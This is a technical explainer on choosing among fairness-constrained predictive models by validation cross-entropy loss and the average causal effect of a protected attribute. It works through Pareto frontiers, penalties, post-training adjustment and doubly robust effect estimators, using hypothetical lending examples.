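# Choosing among fairness-constrained models by validation loss and average causal effect

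## The two scores and the choice between models

A team choosing among fairness-constrained models has trained several versions of one predictive model, each with a different safeguard against discrimination, and must deploy one of these candidates. The predictions usually concern people, as in lending, hiring or medicine, and the team does not want them to discriminate on a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race. A fairness intervention is any change to the data, training or outputs that aims to reduce unfairness.

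The team gives every candidate two scores, computed on data not used in training. Cross-entropy loss measures how well the candidate predicts, and lower is better. The average causal effect (ACE) of the protected attribute measures how much the candidate's predictions depend on that attribute, and closer to zero is usually better. If one candidate scored best on both, the team would choose it, but this is rare because fairness interventions tend to remove information that helped the predictions.

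No standard procedure covers the whole task. Its parts come from research on causal fairness, model selection and less discriminatory algorithms. Much of that research measures unfairness in other ways, such as by the gap in selection rates between groups. In early related work, *Convex Fairness Constrained Model Using Causal Effect Estimators* (2020) used causal-effect estimators to build fair models and then plotted their loss against their bias. On real data, the plotted bias included both the causal effect and group differences with a legitimate explanation.

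### Cross-entropy loss

Suppose a model predicts whether a borrower will repay. Let y be 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not, and let p be the probability of repayment that the model gave beforehand. Over n borrowers the cross-entropy loss is

Loss = −(1/n) Σ [ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

Only one of the two terms applies to each borrower, so the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the borrower's actual outcome. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats.

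If an applicant had a predicted repayment probability of 0.80 and repaid, the loss is −ln 0.80 = 0.223. If a second applicant had a predicted repayment probability of 0.60 and defaulted, the model gave the default a probability of 0.40, so the loss is −ln 0.40 = 0.916. The average loss is 0.570 nats. This corresponds to a probability of e^(−0.570) = 0.57, the geometric mean of 0.80 and 0.40, which can be read as the typical probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A model that predicted 0.5 for everyone would have an average loss of 0.693 nats.

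The loss penalizes confident errors heavily. If the second applicant's predicted probability had been 0.99, the loss on that default would have been 4.6 nats, and a prediction of exactly 1 would have made it infinite. To keep the loss finite, the *log_loss* function in the Python library scikit-learn clips probabilities just short of 0 and 1.

The loss computed on any finite set of cases estimates the expected loss over the whole population, which Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, call the cross-entropy risk. Without a fairness constraint, the true probability of the outcome given the inputs minimises this risk. A constraint that moves predictions away from that probability therefore raises the expected loss, at least for a model that had learned the probability well.

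### The average causal effect on predictions

The definition of the ACE relies on potential outcomes, the values a variable would take under different settings of its causes. Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, write Y(a) for the outcome a person would have if, possibly contrary to fact, the attribute took the value a. The ACE is then the difference between two averages of such outcomes over the whole population. To score a model, the team puts the prediction Ŷ in place of the outcome. For an attribute with values 1 and 0,

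ACE = E[Ŷ(1)] − E[Ŷ(0)]

where E stands for the average over everyone.

Suppose the first of the two applicants belongs to group 1 and has a prediction of 0.80, which would have been 0.70 in group 0. The second belongs to group 0 and has a prediction of 0.60, which would have been 0.74 in group 1. The individual effects are 0.10 and 0.14, so the ACE is 0.12. The gap between the two actual predictions is larger, 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, because the applicants also differ in ways that group membership did not cause. The lender can rerun its model with the group attribute changed, but it has to estimate the ACE because it cannot observe the income the same applicant would have had in the other group.

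The attribute's effect on the prediction is a different quantity from its effect on the real outcome. Group membership may affect whether people repay, perhaps through the wages they can earn. The choice of model does not change that effect at the moment of prediction, but it does determine how much of the effect appears in the predictions. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, prove that the attribute's direct, indirect and spurious effects are the same for the best unconstrained probability score as for the outcome, provided that no hidden factor confounds the relations among the variables. (They state the result for squared-error loss, but the same score also minimises cross-entropy.) A large ACE in an unconstrained model can therefore accurately reflect a disparity in the world, and an ACE of zero does not mean that the disparity has gone.

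The ACE of a predicted probability describes the score before any cut-off turns it into a decision, and a cut-off can widen a small disparity. *Mind the Gap* gives the example of a company that used to hire 49 percent of its female applicants and 51 percent of its male ones. With sex as the only input, the optimal scores are 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man. A cut-off at 0.5 then rejects all the women and accepts all the men, so a disparity of 2 percentage points becomes one of 100.

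### Causal graphs and the paths of an effect

A causal graph shows which variables may affect which, with an arrow for each possible direct influence. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, use a simple template that they call the standard fairness model. Besides the attribute, the outcome and the prediction, it has two groups of variables:

- Confounders are associated with the attribute without being effects of it, and they influence the outcome as well. Plečko and Bareinboim give demographic information and zip code as examples.
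- Mediators lie on a path from the attribute to the outcome, so that the attribute may change them. Education is a typical case.

The team makes an assumption about which variables are mediators, and that assumption affects the ACE. For example, if group membership influences where people can live, then zip code is partly a mediator, and the ACE should include the effect that passes through it.

Confounding can hide a large effect. Nabi and Shpitser construct a hiring example in which the protected attribute is a past conviction and gender is the confounder, since nearly all the men in the data have convictions and nearly all the women do not. The raw hiring rates are similar, at 5.95 percent with a conviction and 5.15 percent without, but within each gender a conviction sharply reduces the chance of being hired. Averaging the rates for men and women, weighted by their overall proportions,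 gives 3.5 percent with a conviction and 12.5 percent without. A conviction therefore lowers the hiring rate by 9 percentage points, even though the raw rates slightly favor people with convictions.

The direct path runs straight from the attribute to the prediction and exists only if the model takes the attribute as an input. Indirect paths run through mediators. *Fair Enough?* (2023) illustrates the difference with graduate admissions at Berkeley. Changing an applicant's gender while holding the department fixed measures the direct effect, and letting the choice of department respond as well adds the indirect effect. Nabi and Shpitser show that the direct and indirect effects, suitably defined, add up to the ACE. A path-specific effect is the effect along a chosen set of paths.

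The ACE therefore counts every causal path as a problem, which is contestable. In Nabi and Shpitser's example, a physical fitness test may be a fair reason to prefer one applicant for construction work but an unfair one for accounting. Plečko and Bareinboim go further in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*. They argue that on a path the law accepts as a business necessity, the effect on the prediction should equal the effect on the real outcome, and that zero is the right target only for the other paths. A team that accepts this argument would replace the ACE with a path-specific effect before comparing candidates. Scoring by the total effect makes sense if the team objects to every path by which the attribute affects the prediction.

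### Training, validation and test data

Both scores are misleading if the team computes them on data used to develop the model. The usual remedy is to split the data into three sets. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) describes using training data to fit each model's parameters, validation data to choose between models, and test data only to assess the procedure once the team has stopped changing it. A score used to choose a model is no longer an independent measure of that model's quality.

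Fairness papers differ in whether they select models on data separate from the test set. *FAIR* (2020), which reweights training examples, trains models on one set, selects among them on a second and reports results on a third. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020) uses only training and testing sets and discards the weaker models based on their testing scores. By the definitions of Baygin and colleagues, that testing set serves as a validation set, and the remaining models still need testing on new data.

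The data should also be split by the unit that will be new in deployment. A lender that will meet new borrowers should keep all of a borrower's loans on the same side of the split and should not count each loan as an independent case. Under an approximation from Baygin and colleagues, 2,000 loans from 1,000 borrowers with two loans each, and a correlation of 0.5 between a borrower's loans, carry about as much information as 1,333 independent loans.

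### A lender with six candidates

A hypothetical lender predicts repayment and has validation data on 2,000 applicants, 1,000 in each of two groups. It has trained six candidate models, four of them with a penalty that grows with the attribute's effect on the predictions. The strength of the penalty differs among these four. The table uses invented numbers and shows the absolute value of the ACE.

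| Candidate | Fairness intervention | Cross-entropy loss (nats) | Absolute ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (unconstrained) | 0.480 | 0.120 |
| B | Weak penalty | 0.484 | 0.080 |
| C | Medium penalty | 0.502 | 0.050 |
| D | Attribute removed from the inputs | 0.505 | 0.070 |
| E | Strong penalty | 0.515 | 0.020 |
| F | Very strong penalty | 0.560 | 0.005 |

Under candidate A, the average predicted probability of repayment would differ by 12 percentage points if everyone belonged to one group rather than the other. Under F, the difference would be half a point, but the typical probability the model assigns to the actual outcome falls from about 0.62 to 0.57. Candidate D has no direct path from the attribute to the prediction, and its remaining effect of 0.070 is through mediators such as income.

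One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. C dominates D because its loss is 0.003 lower and its ACE is 0.020 lower, so a lender that cares only about these two scores has no reason to deploy D. The candidates that no other candidate dominates, here A, B, C, E and F, form the Pareto frontier. In that order, the loss rises and the ACE falls at every step, so switching from any one of them to another improves one score and worsens the other.

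The frontier of a set of trained models covers only those models, so a model that the lender never trained might dominate B. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) derive the frontier over all possible decision rules. They study yes-or-no decisions such as loans, and they measure fairness with scores that compare groups, not with the ACE. They note that a frontier over a restricted set of rules leaves open whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

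How typical is the conflict between the two columns? In Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, the answer from three real datasets is that causal fairness and predictive performance are "almost always in tension". They acknowledge studies that found negligible trade-offs, and they trace much of the disagreement to the fairness measure. Equal error rates across groups, for instance, are compatible with perfect prediction, whereas removing a real causal effect from the predictions is not. The cost need not be large, though. In their analysis of United States census data from 2018, removing the direct effect of gender from salary predictions reduced the gap between men and women substantially for a small increase in error. (That gap was the plain difference in average predictions, which also includes non-causal differences.)

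The lender still has five candidates, and two problems make it hard to choose well among them. The first is sampling noise. All twelve numbers in the table are estimates from 2,000 people, and another 2,000 would have produced different ones. If the losses of individual applicants have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the standard error of each average is about 0.011, nearly three times the difference between A and B. The comparison is more precise than that suggests, because both models are scored on the same applicants and much of the sampling error cancels, but even C's dominance over D rests partly on a difference of 0.003. Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, observe that the literature rarely quantifies this uncertainty and concentrates on finding one model with a suitable trade-off. They study fairness measures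 other than the ACE. Estimates of the ACE have further error because they depend on auxiliary models. A lender that picks the candidate with the best estimated scores will also tend to pick one whose estimates are, by chance, better than its true performance.

The second difficulty would remain with unlimited data. Moving from A to B reduces ACE by 0.040 and adds 0.004 nats of loss, or 0.1 nats per unit of ACE removed. Moving from E to F reduces ACE by 0.015 and adds 0.045 nats, or 3 nats per unit, which is thirty times as much. Neither the validation data nor the definitions of the two scores determine how much added loss is too much. *Pareto Efficient Fairness in Supervised Learning* (2021) leaves the choice along the frontier to the decision-maker's preference between accuracy and fairness, and *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* leaves a practitioner to judge which trade-off is acceptable.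 The lender therefore has to supply a rule that is not in the table, such as a limit on the added loss per unit of ACE removed or a limit on one of the scores.

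## Building the set of candidate models

A selection rule can only pick from the models that the lender has trained. The lender can make these candidates in five common ways: removing the protected attribute from the inputs, putting a hard limit on its effect, adding a causal penalty to the training loss, adjusting the predictions of a finished model, and retraining with new random seeds. Varying the strength of the limit, penalty or adjustment produces more candidates.

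### Removing the attribute

Removing the attribute closes only the direct path. The effect along the indirect paths can even grow, because the model then relies more on the mediators to predict the outcome. For example, if one group earns less, a model without the group variable may give more weight to income. The ACE may therefore fall a lot, a little or not at all. The loss rises to the extent that the attribute helped predict the outcome beyond what the remaining inputs can.

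Removing everything that the attribute affects closes the indirect paths as well. If the causal graph is right, the model's ACE is then exactly zero, but the model can't use income, education or any other mediator. *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues, 2023) includes a model of this kind among its baselines. It is a useful extreme candidate for the lender because any other model with an ACE near zero should have a lower loss.

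### Hard limits on the effect

Nabi and Shpitser fit a model by maximum likelihood, which for a yes-or-no outcome means minimizing cross-entropy loss, but they accept only solutions whose estimated unfair effect lies between two bounds. Narrowing the bounds gives a stricter candidate. In a linear model with one mediator, the direct effect is the attribute's coefficient, so the bounds on that effect constrain a single number, and forcing it to zero is the same as dropping the attribute. With more complex models or more paths, the bounds constrain several coefficients at once and the optimization becomes harder.

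They tried the method on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the commercial risk tool COMPAS had scored before trial. The task was to predict who would reoffend within two years. For illustration, they treated the influence of race through prior convictions as fair and the direct effect of race as unfair. They measured the direct effect as an odds ratio, where 1 means no effect. In the unconstrained model it was 1.3, so changing a defendant's race from white to Black would have multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3. The constrained model had to keep the ratio between 0.95 and 1.05.

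The unconstrained model predicted 67.8 percent of the test cases correctly, the constrained model 66.4 percent, and a model that did not use race 64.0 percent. Dropping race lowered accuracy by 3.8 percentage points, while limiting its effect lowered accuracy by only 1.4, because the constrained model could still use race within the bounds. These accuracy figures have no margins of error, and cross-entropy loss might have ranked the models differently.

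A second experiment, on the Adult dataset of 48,842 census records, was much less favorable to the constraint. The task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and Nabi and Shpitser treated both the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status as unfair. Without the constraint, the odds ratio for the unfair effect was 3.16. Holding it between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 82 to 72 percent. Dropping sex from the inputs left accuracy at 82 percent but, unsurprisingly, did not remove the effect, since marital status was still an input.

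Part of that ten-point loss probably comes from how the constrained model makes predictions. Nabi and Shpitser argue that new people come from the unfair world, so a fair model should not use their observed values for variables whose distributions the constraint has altered. Their constrained model therefore predicts from sex and baseline variables such as age and nationality, and averages over marital status, education and work. The unconstrained model uses all of these variables. The comparison therefore combines the loss from the constraint with the loss from discarding good predictors, and a lender that can keep those predictors may see a smaller loss.

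A hard limit also holds only for the data and effect estimator used in training. A model trained with an upper bound of 0.05 on the ACE may well have an ACE of 0.06 on validation data.

### Causal penalties in the training loss

A penalty replaces the limit with a price. The model minimises

Cross-entropy loss + λ × (measure of unfairness)

where the training penalty λ is zero for the unconstrained model and larger for stricter ones. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) uses this form when the causal graph is only partly known. The unfairness term need not be the ACE, and what happens to the ACE depends on what the term measures.

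Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou (2020), in *Counterfactual fairness*, penalize the direct effect. Their models do not take the attribute as an input, but other inputs can act as proxies for it and absorb its direct effect on the outcome. Before training, they estimate each person's propensity score, the probability of belonging to group 1 given the other inputs. They also compute a corrected target, in which each group's outcomes move halfway towards the other's along the direct path. At every training step, they fit a small regression of the model's current predictions on the attribute and the propensity score. The penalty grows with the attribute's coefficient in that regression, and with any dependence on the propensity score beyond what the corrected target would have. The lender needs the attribute only for training, which helps when it cannot ask new applicants for it.

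On synthetic data, the penalty shrank the weights on pure proxies to zero but not those on legitimate mediators, as intended. On the Adult data, the strongest penalty reduced the accuracy of a boosted-tree model from about 0.85 to 0.83 and the gap in selection rates between men and women from 0.10 to 0.06. On credit data for 71,809 customers, with age as the attribute, precision fell from 0.96 to 0.89 and the gap from 0.28 to 0.09. A logistic regression on the same credit data hardly changed, which Di Stefano and colleagues attribute to the model being too simple to have learned the direct effect. They report the selection-rate gap, not the ACE. This penalty would not reduce the ACE to zero anyway, because it is designed to leave the indirect effect alone.

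*Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) goes further in protecting legitimate paths. Its training loss has two penalties with separate strengths. One reduces the predictions' sensitivity along disallowed paths, and the other keeps their sensitivity along allowed paths close to the unconstrained model's. This method suits a team that accepts the business-necessity argument and so scores its candidates by a path-specific effect.

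The method of Ma and colleagues is stricter than a penalty on the average effect. A generative network first estimates the mediators each person would have had in the other group, and the penalty is the average squared change in the prediction when those mediators replace the real ones. The square of an average cannot exceed the average of the squares, so if the square root of this penalty is 0.05, the ACE is at most 0.05, provided the generated mediators are accurate. Ma and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 1 on the Adult data and found that accuracy fell as fairness improved.

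A penalty on the total effect is closest to the lender's own score. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Fair Node Classification on Non-IID Graph Data*, developed one for people linked in a network, where one person's attribute may affect another's features. They train a generative model to estimate everyone's features, first if the whole population had one value of the attribute and then if it had the other. The penalty is λ times the difference in the rate of favorable predictions between the two cases.

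| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit (30,000 card users) | Unconstrained | 0.819 | 0.071 |
| Credit | Causal penalty | 0.805 | 0.004 |
| German (1,000 bank clients) | Unconstrained | 0.976 | 0.608 |
| German | Causal penalty | 0.928 | 0.003 |

Penalties on other measures did not lower the total effect as much. On the German data, a penalty on the gap in selection rates cut that gap to 0.005 but left a total effect of 0.27. Dai and colleagues measured these effects with the same generative model that supplied their penalty, which favors their method. But they also ran it on two partly simulated datasets where they knew the true effect. The effect fell from 0.196 to 0.001 on one and from 0.688 to 0.007 on the other, while accuracy dropped by 4 and 2 points, respectively. So the low effects are not just an artefact of the measurement, at least when the method's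 assumptions about the network hold.

### Adjusting predictions after training

Nabi and Benkeser start from the unconstrained model and derive the change to its predictions that achieves a given reduction in ACE with the smallest increase in loss. They express this change as a formula, so a lender can train one predictive model and calculate as many adjusted versions as it likes. The lender also needs nuisance models, which are auxiliary models used only to estimate the causal effect. For the total effect, the main nuisance model estimates the probability of belonging to each group given the confounders.

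Write ψ₀ for the true probability of the outcome given a person's profile, meaning the attribute and all other inputs, and ψ for the adjusted prediction. Two gradients determine the adjustment. For cross-entropy, the gradient of the expected loss is

(ψ − ψ₀) / (ψ(1 − ψ))

It is zero when the prediction equals the true probability, so small moves away from ψ₀ cost almost nothing. The gradient of the constraint measures how strongly a change in the prediction for that profile moves the ACE. It is

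D = 1/P(group 1 | confounders) for people in group 1

D = −1/P(group 0 | confounders) for people in group 0

The prediction that minimises the loss plus λ times the ACE is the one at which the loss gradient and λD sum to zero. Multiplying out gives a quadratic equation for each profile:

λDψ² − (1 + λD)ψ + ψ₀ = 0

Only one root lies between 0 and 1, namely

ψ = [1 + λD − √((1 + λD)² − 4λDψ₀)] / (2λD)

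The paper's printed version adds the square root for group 0, which gives an impossible probability, so an implementation should subtract it for both groups. As λ rises from zero, the solutions trace a path from the unconstrained model to one with no effect. In practice, Nabi and Benkeser replace ψ₀ and D with estimates and find the end of the path by a grid search over λ.

Suppose borrowers are randomly assigned to the two groups with equal probability, there are no other inputs, and the true repayment probabilities are 0.7 in group 1 and 0.5 in group 0. Then D is 2 for group 1 and −2 for group 0. At λ = 0.1, the equation for group 1 is 0.2ψ² − 1.2ψ + 0.7 = 0, which gives a predicted repayment probability of 0.655.

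| λ | Prediction, group 1 | Prediction, group 0 | ACE | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.6520 |
| 0.1 | 0.655 | 0.550 | 0.105 | 0.6568 |
| 0.208 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.6730 |
| 0.3 | 0.552 | 0.638 | −0.087 | 0.6951 |

Removing the average causal effect (ACE) raises validation loss by 0.0210 nats, but roughly halving it raises the loss by only 0.0048, about a quarter as much. The increase in loss is approximately proportional to the square of the ACE removed, so the first reductions add little loss and later ones add more. Beyond λ = 0.208, the effect changes sign and the loss keeps rising, so the model at λ = 0.208 dominates all candidates with larger λ.

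Dropping the attribute would also have led to a prediction of 0.6 for everyone here, because there are no mediators or confounders, but that will not usually happen. Giving everyone group 0's prediction of 0.5 also removes the effect, but it raises the loss to 0.6931, an increase nearly twice as large as necessary. The first steps toward zero effect raise the loss only slightly because the starting model is close to the true probabilities, and this may not hold for a badly fitted model.

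With confounders, the adjustment mainly changes predictions for people with rare profiles. For example, in a region where only one resident in ten belongs to group 1, lowering the prediction for group 1 borrowers lowers the ACE in proportion to the region's whole population, because the ACE averages over everyone there as if they all belonged to group 1. The loss counts only the one resident in ten who actually does. Per unit of ACE removed, this change therefore adds one ninth as much loss as the same change in a region where nine residents in ten belong to group 1.

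An example from Nabi and Benkeser shows how uneven the adjustment can be. It uses squared error and a continuous outcome, for which the adjustment is proportional to D. The attribute raises the outcome by 0.75 for everyone, and the share of people in group 1 rises from 12 percent at one end of the confounder's range to 88 percent at the other. By their formula, the fair predictions for group 1 are 1.12 lower than the unconstrained ones where group 1 is rarest, but only 0.15 lower where it is most common. For cross-entropy, the formula also includes the factor ψ(1 − ψ), which shrinks the adjustment for predictions near 0 or 1, where errors can add most to the loss.

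If the constraint covers only the direct effect, the size of the adjustment also depends on the mediators, and the largest adjustments in group 1 go to people whose mediators would be more typical of group 0. Nabi and Benkeser acknowledge that some people bear most of the correction, and they suggest checking who those people are. The lender also has the least data on the rarest profiles, so it estimates D worst where D is largest.

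### Retraining with new seeds

A developer can produce candidate models without any fairness intervention by retraining the same model with a different random seed or on resampled training data. This relies on model multiplicity, the term *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) uses for the fact that most problems have many models with about the same accuracy that make different individual predictions, and so may differ in how they treat groups. The paper argues that with some effort a developer can almost certainly find a model with less disparity than its baseline and no noticeable loss of accuracy.

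That literature mostly measures disparity by outcomes such as selection rates, but the reasoning also applies to the ACE because the loss is flat near its minimum. In the two-group example above, models within 0.001 nats of the lowest loss can have an ACE from about 0.16 to 0.24. The results of Dai and colleagues suggest that real models can vary far more. Over five runs on the small German dataset, the total effect of their unconstrained model had a mean of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.26, while accuracy varied by only 0.003.

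Changing the random seed produces candidates that vary around the unconstrained model but don't tend towards a lower ACE. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) trained 10,000 models of each type by resampling the data or changing the seed, and simulated searches of 1 to 100 draws from them. According to the paper, finding a classifier on the Pareto frontier for unseen data this way would take extraordinary luck. Retraining is therefore useful for finding small improvements in ACE without raising the validation loss, but it is unlikely to reduce ACE from 0.12 to 0.02. It is more useful when combined with a penalty, because training with several seeds at each value of λ shows whether the difference between two candidates comes from the penalty or from chance.

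### How many candidates, and at which values of λ

Random retraining has quickly diminishing returns. If the models are independent draws, the chance that the next one has a lower ACE than all n before it is 1 in n + 1, so after 19 models it is 5 percent. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) turns this kind of reasoning into a stopping rule, which bounds what a developer could still gain by continuing and ends the search when that gain no longer justifies more retraining. The paper presents the rule as one part of a larger search, in which developers would also question the model's assumptions and variables.

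The spacing of the λ values in a penalty matters more than their number, and a good spacing depends on the form of the penalty. Even steps work well when the penalty is λ times the ACE, as in the table for the two groups. If the penalty is λ times the square of the ACE, the same example needs a λ of about 0.5 to bring the ACE down to 0.1, about 10 for 0.01 and about 100 for 0.001. A grid for a squared penalty should therefore rise by a roughly constant factor, as in 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10.

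Di Stefano and colleagues used 40 values of λ, from 0 to 0.975 in steps of 0.025, but they multiplied the ordinary loss by 1 − λ. The weight of their penalty relative to the loss is therefore λ/(1 − λ), which rises from 0.03 at λ = 0.025 to 39 at λ = 0.975. The same λ can thus give the penalty a very different relative weight in two papers. For high values of λ, they first trained the model with a weak penalty and then increased it slowly. A lender could try the same if its strictest candidates have an erratic loss.

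The safest way to choose values of λ is to space the candidates by their ACE. The lender can train one model without a penalty and one with a penalty strong enough to bring the ACE close to zero, then add values of λ wherever neighboring candidates have very different effects. If it already has a target ACE, a binary search over λ is quicker. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) builds limits on group gaps into the network itself, but for the penalty method it uses as a comparison, it retrains over a grid and keeps the smallest λ that satisfies the limits. Searching for a single model like this is efficient when the limits are fixed in advance, but a lender that has yet to decide how much loss it will accept needs several models to compare.

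A grid finer than the validation data can resolve adds little. If the lender can distinguish two candidates only when their ACEs differ by about 0.02, seven candidates are enough to cover the range from 0.12 to zero. Adjustment after training can produce hundreds of versions with very little computation, but most would be indistinguishable, and each additional candidate increases the chance that a model scores best on the validation set by luck.

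## Estimating the average causal effect on validation data

The lender can compute each candidate's loss directly from the validation data, but estimating the ACE takes five steps:

1. Draw the causal graph and decide which variables are confounders and which are mediators.
2. Choose the effect to score: the total effect, or a path-specific effect if some paths are legitimate.
3. Fit the nuisance models on data outside the validation set.
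4. Run every candidate on the validation set and combine its predictions with the nuisance models into an estimate.
5. Compute a standard error for each estimate and for the differences between candidates.

The first two steps depend on judgement. If the graph omits a confounder or has a wrong arrow, every formula below can give a biased estimate.

### Changing the attribute alone

The easiest check is to switch the group variable in each applicant's record and rerun the model, but this measures only the effect along the direct path. Candidate D does not take the group variable as an input, so the check would give an effect of zero instead of 0.070.

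Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* where the simple switch would miss nearly all of the effect. They trained three classifiers to flag suspicious transfers in a synthetic dataset of about 5 million bank transactions. The protected attribute was the sending country, and the mediator was a measure of the number and size of an account's transactions. They treated each trained classifier as a known function and fitted a separate regression to predict what an account's activity would be in another country.

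Each of 21 countries was compared with the United States, and each effect was divided by the classifier's flagging rate if every transaction came from the United States. For a boosted-tree classifier, the median direct effect was −0.01, the median indirect effect was 0.51, and the median total effect was 0.49, an increase of about half in the flagging rate. Changing only the country label would have suggested that the country hardly mattered. In one of the two neural networks, however, the direct effects ranged from −0.79 to 5.90, so a team cannot assume that the indirect effect is always larger.

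Part of the 0.51 may come from the method. The mediator regression gives each transaction a single fitted value, without the random spread of real accounts, and a nonlinear classifier can respond to that loss of spread even if the country has no effect. A lender that simulates mediators should instead draw them from a distribution, generating each applicant's mediators for both groups and running the candidate model on both versions. With many mediators, this requires a model of their joint distribution, which is hard to get right. For the total effect, the lender can avoid this problem by using only the group, the confounders and the predictions.

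### Three estimators of the total effect

Let G be 1 or 0 according to the person's group, X the confounders and Ŷ the candidate's prediction. The estimators use two kinds of nuisance model:

- The propensity score e(X) is the probability of belonging to group 1 given the confounders.
- The regressions r₁(X) and r₀(X) give the average prediction among people with confounders X in group 1 and in group 0. They leave out the mediators on purpose, so that the mediators can differ between the groups as they do in the data.

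The plug-in estimator averages the difference between the two regressions over everyone in the validation set:

Plug-in = (1/n) Σ [ r₁(Xᵢ) − r₀(Xᵢ) ]

The inverse-probability-weighted estimator uses the predictions themselves and gives more weight to people whose group is rare among those with the same confounders:

Weighted = (1/n) Σ [ GᵢŶᵢ / e(Xᵢ) − (1 − Gᵢ)Ŷᵢ / (1 − e(Xᵢ)) ]

In practice it is safer to divide each group's weighted sum by the sum of its weights, as *Convex Fairness Constrained Model Using Causal Effect Estimators* does, because each term is then a true average of predictions. The doubly robust estimator starts from the plug-in estimate and uses the weights to correct the regressions' errors:

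Doubly robust = (1/n) Σ [ r₁(Xᵢ) − r₀(Xᵢ) + Gᵢ(Ŷᵢ − r₁(Xᵢ)) / e(Xᵢ) − (1 − Gᵢ)(Ŷᵢ − r₀(Xᵢ)) / (1 − e(Xᵢ)) ]

Suppose age is the only confounder and candidate A's mean predictions on the 2,000 validation applicants are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Age | Group 1 | Group 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or over | 0.80 (800 people) | 0.70 (400 people) | 0.10 |
| Under 40 | 0.65 (200 people) | 0.50 (600 people) | 0.15 |

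The mean prediction is 0.77 in group 1 and 0.58 in group 0, a gap of 0.19. The plug-in estimator weights the within-age differences by the age distribution of all applicants and gives 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12. The weighted estimator gives an older member of group 1, whose propensity score is 2/3, a weight of 1.5, and a younger member, whose score is 1/4, a weight of 4. The weighted means are 0.74 and 0.62, so this estimate is also 0.12.

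The estimators give different results when a nuisance model is wrong. The next table shows their estimates when the lender leaves age out of one or both models.

| Estimator | Both models include age | Propensity score ignores age | Regressions ignore age | Both ignore age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Weighted | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Doubly robust | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

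The plug-in estimator requires correct regressions, the weighted estimator requires a correct propensity score, and the doubly robust estimator requires either one. All three also require overlap, meaning that both groups include people at every value of the confounders. If no one under 40 belonged to group 1, the data would contain no information about the candidate model's predictions for people under 40 in that group.

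*Convex Fairness Constrained Model Using Causal Effect Estimators*, which introduces the FairCEE method, compared these approaches on synthetic data with a known causal effect. It also tested the plain group gap and stratification, which compares the groups within bands of the propensity score. The table gives the squared error of each estimate.

| Synthetic dataset | Group gap | Stratification | Weighted | Doubly robust |
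|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent of people in one group | 48.6 | 10.3 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Few features | 9.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Groups very different in their confounders | 110.5 | 14.9 | 21.4 | 1.6 |

The weighted and doubly robust estimators are about equally accurate on the first two datasets, but on the third the weighted estimator does worse than stratification. The paper attributes this to a wrong propensity model, but poor overlap is at least as likely a cause. The confounders were normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, so a logistic regression would have had the right form. But many of the true propensity scores would have been close to 0 or 1, giving a few people very large weights.

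These errors concern the attribute's effect on the outcomes in the data. When FairCEE turns the doubly robust formula into a training constraint, it replaces the outcomes with predictions but keeps regressions fitted to the outcomes. A lender scoring candidate models should instead fit the regressions to each candidate's own predictions, because only those regressions can correct the estimate if the propensity score is wrong. This requires one propensity model for the whole comparison and a new pair of regressions for each candidate.

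Double robustness also helps when both models are slightly wrong. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) shows for a related measure that the main bias comes from the product of the two models' errors, divided by the share of people in group 1. With groups of equal size, a propensity score off by 0.1 everywhere and a regression off by 0.05 would produce a bias of 0.01. The paper's simulations also show that when one model is wrong, the estimate can be sound while its confidence interval misses the true value more often than it should.

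### Fitting the nuisance models on other data

A flexible nuisance model can overfit the data it was fitted to. In an extreme case, the propensity model gives nearly every member of group 1 a score close to 1 and everyone else a score close to 0. All the weights are then about 1, so they no longer adjust for confounding. Fitting the nuisance models on the training data and applying them to the validation set avoids this, as long as the training data record each person's group.

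If the lender has no suitable data outside the validation set, it can use cross-fitting. It divides the validation set into, say, five folds, fits the nuisance models on four of them, applies them to the fifth, and repeats this for each fold. Each person's nuisance values then come from models fitted without that person's record. *Causal Fairness Analysis of ADHD Status and High School STEM Outcomes* (2026) combines cross-fitting with a doubly robust estimator for this reason.

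Splitting the data makes rare categories harder to handle, since a fold may contain almost no examples of them. *PopResume* (2026), which estimates path-specific effects in AI résumé screeners, merges rare categories into broader ones to keep its estimates stable. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (2025) uses five folds and clips propensity scores to between 0.0001 and 0.9999, which prevents division by zero but still allows weights as large as 10,000. A lender with 2,000 applicants may prefer limits of 0.02 and 0.98, which cap the weights at 50 but introduce some bias.

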